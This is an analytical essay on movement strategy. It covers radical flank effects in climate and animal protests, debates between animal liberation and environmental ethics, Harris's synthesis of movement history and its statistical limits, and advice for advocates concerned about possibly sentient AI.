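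### Do radicals help moderates?

Some radical environmentalists thought Earth Day did not go nearly far enough, and one called it "a con game set up by the establishment". A company president refused to sponsor it, partly because he suspected that "militants" were involved. Animal Charity Evaluators saw no evidence that the event had distracted people from other issues, and concluded that moderate strategies can succeed despite radical criticism. It added that the argument over Earth Day may have brought the event more news coverage.

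A movement's radical flank has the more extreme demands or methods, and its moderate flank has the more mainstream ones. The radical flank effect is the change in support for the moderates that the radicals cause. Radicals might increase that support by making moderates look reasonable by contrast, or reduce it by damaging the whole movement's reputation.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports online tests of both possibilities. In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two invented animal rights groups, one after the other. The second, People Against Cruelty to Animals, held peaceful demonstrations against factory farming, and everyone read the same description of it.

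The researchers varied the first group's demands and methods separately. The group demanded either better farm conditions and less meat-eating or a complete end to the use of animals. Its methods were either marches and teach-ins or blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocating violence against farmers.

When the first group used the harsher methods, average support for the peaceful group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 when it used the milder ones. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a hundred-point scale. Both effects were small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. People saw the peaceful group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Harsh methods did not reduce people's willingness to eat less meat or their support for climate policy, and the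 benefit to the peaceful group did not depend on which party people favoured.

Calling for an end to all animal use reduced the first group's support by 1.9 points, about twice as much as harsh methods did, and had no clear effect on support for the peaceful group. When the first group made this radical demand, its harsh methods barely changed support for the peaceful group, which was 5.17 with them and 5.12 without. When the first group's demands were moderate, the figures were 5.32 and 4.90. The difference between these two effects fell just short of statistical significance, but it is a reason to doubt that militant vegans make welfare reformers more popular.

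The distinction also applies to the environmental cases. Earth Day's radical critics differed from its organisers mainly in what they wanted, so on this evidence they probably did little to make it more popular. The British group Just Stop Oil was radical in its tactics but more moderate in its aims. It blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting, but it mainly demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. The Labour government later adopted a ban on new North Sea oil and gas licences.

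### The evidence from real protests

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast because people read about the two groups in quick succession. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the effect in a real campaign. The polling company YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

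Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the survey, equated this rise with 1.75 million people, but Just Stop Oil probably caused only part of it. On the survey's scales, each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time and may explain some of the rest. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys. It rose slightly less among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased than among everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant.

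Other experiments have had mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave people fake newspaper articles about two protests. A radical flank increased support for moderates in a British dispute over sustainable university catering (485 participants), but in an American protest against fracking (455 participants) it only reduced support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a survey experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, found no benefit to a moderate group. Extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies, and more extreme protests reduced it further. This experiment deserves more weight than any one of the others because it was much larger.

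The moderates' response to the radicals may matter. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the moderates in the American experiments gained support without commenting on the radicals.

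Studies also disagree about whether disruption damages the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. The researchers found that extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but found no evidence that they lowered support for climate action. Joly and colleagues likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests without becoming significantly less supportive of the protesters' goals. The French results, however, suggest that disruption does damage the cause.

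Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed Just Stop Oil over three years in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. The group was very good at getting attention. The number of British press articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, during a wave of its protests, though the political argument over licences was growing at the same time. The group was much less successful at explaining itself. Of 250 people surveyed that July, 83 per cent had heard of it, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

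Opinion turned against a ban on new licences that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the dip to the government's arguments about energy security, and conclude that Just Stop Oil's effect on opinion was neither helpful nor harmful. The consequences for the activists were clearer, as ministers cited the group to justify tougher protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five members to between four and five years in prison.

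*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments in Germany. It compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with that of the more moderate Fridays for Future. When Last Generation had been in the news more over the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future. Comments were also more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but less favourable in right-leaning ones. The benefits did not last, and the long-term effect on comments in left-leaning outlets was negative.

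Animal campaigns may follow a different course. *Better for Animals*, a more recent review of the evidence on protest by Animal Charity Evaluators, describes case studies in which awareness of protests at first worsened attitudes towards animals. In one, involving the British group Animal Rising, the damage appeared to fade, and months later attitudes had improved and the group had gained donations and sign-ups. The charity considers the evidence inconclusive on whether radical or moderate nonviolent protest works better.

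## What Sentience Institute advised advocates of sentient beings

Many conservationists want to protect species and ecosystems rather than individual animals, even though wildlife protection looks like the branch of environmentalism closest to animal advocacy. In 1980 the philosopher Callicott argued in *Animal Liberation* that protecting individual animals and protecting species and ecosystems rest on different moral theories and often conflict.

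Callicott described animal liberationists as followers of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who held that pain is bad whoever feels it and that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. Callicott preferred the "land ethic" of the conservationist Aldo Leopold, which judges an action by whether it preserves the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". That community includes plants, soil and water as well as animals. Callicott argued that the good of a whole can differ from the sum of the good of its parts. Vigorous exercise, for instance, strains the body and wears out cells faster, but it is good for the person. The comparison fails on the point that matters most to animal advocates, because cells, unlike animals such as deer, cannot feel.

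Under the land ethic, people may have a duty to shoot deer where a growing herd is damaging its surroundings. A honeybee deserves more moral attention than a rabbit, because more of nature depends on the bee. Farm animals rank very low. Callicott called them "living artifacts" and wrote that it made almost as much sense to talk about the natural behaviour of tables and chairs as that of chickens. He still condemned the misery of veal calves and laboratory rabbits, but thought it did not belong in the same discussion as whaling.

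Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, made the conflict starker by considering how wild animals die. A cod may produce a million young, but in a stable population only one on average survives to replace each parent. The rest starve, freeze, fall ill or are killed by predators. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1975 book gave animal liberation its name, held that society should relieve animal suffering wherever it can at a reasonable cost to itself. Sagoff replied that society should then start in the wild, and suggested leaving out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heating animals' dens and turning national parks into farms. An environmentalist would find these ideas absurd, but Sagoff thought a consistent follower of Singer had to take them seriously. He concluded that "environmentalists cannot be animal liberationists".

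Sagoff's argument depends on a duty to relieve suffering whatever its cause. Most campaigns against factory farming need only the weaker principle that people should not inflict needless pain, which he said nobody denies. Even someone who accepts the stronger duty could oppose heated dens for wild animals, because nobody knows enough about ecosystems to be confident that such schemes would reduce suffering. But Sentience Institute wants society to consider every sentient being, so it cannot treat wild animals as outside its concern.

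### Rats and seabirds

Suppose rats from a ship are eating the eggs and chicks of a rare seabird that nests on only one island. Poison would save the colony, but the rats would die slowly and in pain.

The choice is easy under the land ethic because rats are common and new to the island, while the loss of the seabird would be permanent. Callicott holds that an individual animal's value falls as its species becomes more numerous.

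A utilitarian would compare the rats' suffering with that of all the chicks they would otherwise eat, and might also approve of the poison. But the seabird's rarity would not matter in itself, so a utilitarian could give the same answer for a common gull. Somebody who believes that every such animal has an equal right to life, as the philosopher Tom Regan argued, would find it hard to allow the killing. Singer suggested feeding pests contraceptives instead of poison. This would be kinder to the rats, but they would keep eating chicks for the rest of their lives, and the colony might not survive that long.

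### How the institute ranked environmental messages

In June 2017 Sentience Institute published a summary of the evidence on the main disagreements in animal advocacy. One was whether people promoting animal-free food should talk about animals, the environment or human health when, for example, a billboard has room for only one statistic. The institute ranked the three topics on nine criteria, with 1 as the most promising.

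| Criterion | Animals | Environment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with concern for sentient individuals ("value alignment") | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Inspires leaders of the animal-free food movement | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Provokes moral outrage | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Does not look like a fad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Experts agree about the harm | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Animal advocacy researchers favour it | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Appeals to self-interest | 3 | 2 | 1 |
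| Has mainstream acceptance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Resembles what worked in past movements | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Environmental arguments ranked last on value alignment because environmentalists often want to preserve ecosystems and landscapes, which are not sentient. People's motives matter because they affect what people do next. In the institute's example, someone who starts a food company out of concern for animals might make fish substitutes, to reduce the number of farmed animals as much as possible, while someone concerned about health might make beef substitutes. Concern about the climate would also be a reason to make beef substitutes, but a diner who switches from beef to chicken increases the number of farmed animals.

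Researchers in the field also worried that promoting environmentalism could make people care less about wild animals' wellbeing by teaching them to value biodiversity and ecosystems instead. This was a widely shared opinion rather than an experimental result. Before publishing, the institute asked 15 people for comments, choosing them partly for how long they had thought about these questions.

The rankings are less decisive than the column of ones suggests. The historical criterion rests on a single movement, British antislavery, and the result on value alignment follows almost directly from the institute's own values. A campaigner who just wants people to eat fewer animals might care more about mainstream acceptance, on which the environment ranks above animals. The institute also acknowledged that an established climate activist might do better with environmental arguments.

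### Do the two kinds of concern go together?

In *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, Jamieson (1998) replied to Callicott that concern for animals is consistent with strong environmental commitments. Animals live in environments, so anyone who cares about jaguars has a reason to protect the rainforest. People can also value a forest for its own sake, as they do a painting, even though neither can feel.

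By then Callicott had given up many of his conclusions from 1980. In *‘Back Together Again’ Again* (1998), he agreed that the two camps were natural allies with common enemies, such as people who clear rainforest for cattle pasture. But he still thought his basic distinction was sound. He pointed out that what helps one animal often harms another. For example, spotted owls may need old forest, while deer thrive on the shoots that grow after loggers clear it. He also asked when the value of a forest should outweigh the life of an animal. The seabird case depends on that question, which Jamieson had not settled.

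The institute's polling somewhat supports the idea of an alliance. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey questioned a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2021. Sentience Institute (2022) reported that people who showed more moral consideration for animals and the environment also tended to show more for sentient AI. About 75 per cent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48 per cent agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle.

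If environmental concern used up people's sympathy, the correlation should have been negative, so the result counts against the strongest form of the researchers' worry. It does not show that an environmental campaign makes anyone care more about other beings, because some people may be more sympathetic in general, or readier to agree with survey questions. It also doesn't settle the narrower worry about wild animals, since someone can care about nature, animals and AI and still want to poison the rats.

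### The synthesis of 2021 and its statistics

Harris's synthesis of movement history combined a search for findings that recurred in several case studies with a statistical analysis. For the analysis, Harris scored each movement on 43 metrics, including its success, roughly how it divided its resources among tactics, and its position on choices such as confrontation or cooperation. The success score was the average of four others, which measured changes in institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions the movement had targeted.

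Harris then calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of metrics. A Spearman correlation measures how closely the movements' rankings on two metrics agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). Harris counted a correlation as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that if the two metrics were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong would appear by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

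The synthesis covers eight movements, counting the outside studies of children's rights, environmentalism and climate change. Harris scored the American and European branches separately for both antislavery and the anti-death penalty movement, which makes ten sets of scores if every movement was scored. With ten sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, so the method would miss most moderate relationships. Harris therefore did not treat a non-significant result as evidence that two things were unrelated.

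The larger problem is the number of possible tests. Forty-three metrics make 903 pairs (43 × 42 ÷ 2). If Harris had tested every pair and none of the relationships were real, about 5 per cent of them, or 45, would still have passed. Harris did not test them all, and left out some significant results that seemed especially misleading, so the number of false positives is smaller than 45 but harder to estimate.

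Michael St. Jules raised this problem in a comment on the forum copy of the synthesis and asked whether Harris had adjusted for it. Harris had not, and replied that the analysis was exploratory. The usual simple adjustment divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With only 40 tests, the threshold would be 0.00125, and a correlation across ten movements would have to be nearly 0.9 to meet it. St. Jules expected that few if any of the results would survive, and suggested reporting what share of all the tests had been significant; a share close to 5 per cent would suggest that the results were due to chance.

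One person scored both how each movement spent its resources and how well it did, so an impression of success could easily have influenced the other scores, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that. Harris described the statistics as one input to the analysis rather than the main basis for its conclusions, which is about as much weight as they deserve. The scores are in a separate spreadsheet. The synthesis lists antislavery and children's rights among the most successful movements but does not give environmentalism's rank.

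### Individual and institutional tactics

Harris advised animal advocates to spend less on individual tactics, meant to change what people eat one person at a time, and more on institutional tactics, meant to change laws, companies and other organisations. In 2016 the largest American farmed animal groups spent 46 per cent of their resources on public opinion and individual diets and only 7 per cent on policy and law.

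The advice draws mainly on the history of other movements. American opponents of slavery urged shoppers to buy "free produce", made without slave labour, but few did. Fair Trade campaigns raised awareness but did not change how most people shopped. The British Parliament, by contrast, abolished slavery while it was still practised.

Environmentalism is the exception, because the synthesis counts recycling as a success for individual tactics. It also cites recycling as evidence that such tactics can reach people who would never join a movement, since even Americans with little sympathy for environmentalism recycle at least occasionally. But the success was partly institutional, because households depend on local authorities to collect and sort their recycling.

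A footnote to the synthesis mentions moral licensing. Harris suspected it might apply mainly to consumption and gave more weight to evidence that people who buy ethically are more likely to join other kinds of activism. Later research on licensing suggests this was a good decision, although people who already lean towards activism may also be the most likely to buy Fair Trade coffee.

Harris wanted advocates to keep using individual tactics. The synthesis recommends aiming them at mainstream consumers rather than near-vegans, and inviting people who complete a vegan pledge to support campaigns against companies. It also found that movements which changed institutions tended to change individual behaviour too, so the two approaches may reinforce each other.

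Harris thought advocates using institutional tactics relied too heavily on campaigns to make companies improve their standards. More successful movements had devoted less of their effort to such campaigns. St. Jules pointed out that the antislavery and children's rights movements were also older, and that companies have more influence today. If companies commit to a reform first, they have less reason to fight a law that also binds their competitors. Harris had not checked for changes over time, and reported only a small change of view because of the correlation. A better argument for variety is that each tactic probably has some easy wins, such as persuading a company to drop a product that brings in little profit. The DDT lawsuit is an environmental example of another tactic that worked.

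Harris also warned that small reforms can backfire. Lawsuits over conditions in American prisons may have encouraged the government to build more of them, and working with large companies seems to have lowered Fair Trade standards. Advocates should therefore avoid presenting a larger cage as the solution. St. Jules replied that welfare reforms have an advantage that many other reforms lack, because they make meat and eggs more expensive, which helps plant-based substitutes compete. Harris thought some other reforms had similar effects, such as laws that make abortion more costly, but agreed that movements differ in many ways.

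### Public opinion and publicity

The most contentious advice was to seek ways to bypass public opinion. Harris found cases of lawmakers acting without public support, as when European governments abolished the death penalty while many voters still supported it, and thought that lawmakers' attitudes mattered more than the public's. The synthesis limits this advice to suitable conditions, since unpopular laws are easier to pass where voters cannot call a referendum, and politicians pay less attention to public opinion on technical matters, such as food labels, than on moral ones, such as a ban on factory farming.

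A commenter from Animal Rebellion worried that advocates would win the technical battles and then lack the support they needed for a ban. Harris guessed that opinion would tend to follow the law, but accepted that a radical victory could provoke a backlash and that starting with less important issues might be wise. Another commenter, Saulius, asked what leverage animal advocates had for passing unpopular laws when the farming industry had far more political power. Harris conceded that the industry might currently benefit more from such methods.

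There is little support in the environmental record for bypassing the public. Public anger helped produce the Clean Air Act, and even the DDT ban, which Congress did not vote on, came after years of public worry about pesticides.

Public opinion on farming is also hard to gauge. In Sentience Institute's 2021 survey on animals and food, 49.1 per cent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Far fewer have stopped eating meat, so advocates would be unwise to assume that as many would vote for a ban.

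Harris also recommended that advocates put less effort into raising issue salience, the amount of public attention an issue receives. The case studies gave weak evidence that high salience can make laws harder to pass, and the wider literature on lobbying was mixed. Harris acknowledged finding no direct evidence for the further suggestion that attention is especially harmful to unpopular proposals. St. Jules noted that the journalist Ezra Klein had similarly argued that attention polarises people. The partisan history of American environmentalism is compatible with this argument.

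The commenter from Animal Rebellion asked how this fitted with the synthesis's other claim that media coverage can encourage institutional change. Harris answered that coverage can help or harm, depending on its content. In response to evidence that Extinction Rebellion had shifted opinion cheaply, Harris called the shift impressive but noted that opinion had already been moving in that direction and that changes in attitude tend to fade.

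Academics who study protest are more favourable to disruption. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) questioned 120 of them, who ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, above gaining media coverage. Sixty-nine per cent thought disruption was effective for issues that already have high awareness and support, such as climate change. Earth Day also drew huge attention and seems to have done lasting good. Harris's advice makes more sense as a warning against gimmicks, such as sexualised images of women and cartoonish animal costumes, than as a general rule against publicity.

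### Artificial sentience

For people concerned about possibly sentient AI, Harris recommended building a credible, professional movement before seeking mass support. Harris based this on contrasts within other movements. Members of Parliament led the British campaign against the slave trade before it mobilised the public, and Britain was among the first countries to abolish the trade. The American Anti-Slavery Society went to the public early, grew quickly and won little at first. But slavery was far more deeply rooted in the American economy and constitution, which would have slowed any strategy.

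The environmental case is less clear-cut, because Carson won over the public and the president's scientists at about the same time, and Earth Day came before the movement had most of its lawyers and lobbyists.

Many specialists now favour an order similar to the one Harris proposed. In interviews between February and April 2026, 29 experts on digital minds and related subjects generally preferred building institutions quietly and gradually to running loud public campaigns. They feared that campaigners would sound like part of the AI industry's marketing, provoke opposition from companies or fall out with people working on AI safety. All 25 who discussed international coordination among experts supported it.

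This agreement is weaker evidence for Harris's advice than it seems, because many of the interviewees worked on AI safety in Britain or the United States and may share its assumptions. The synthesis also called legislative tactics promising for future sentient beings, whereas almost all of the interviewees thought it was too early for legislation. *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance* similarly warns against learning by trial and error, because a bad start could end the whole effort early.

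Waiting also has drawbacks. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that Americans' moral concern for particular kinds of AI rose between 2021 and 2023, so opinions are forming whether or not advocates campaign. Legislators in several American states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, and some of the bills would declare that AI cannot be sentient. All 27 experts who discussed these bills had concerns about them, though many doubted the bills would have much effect.
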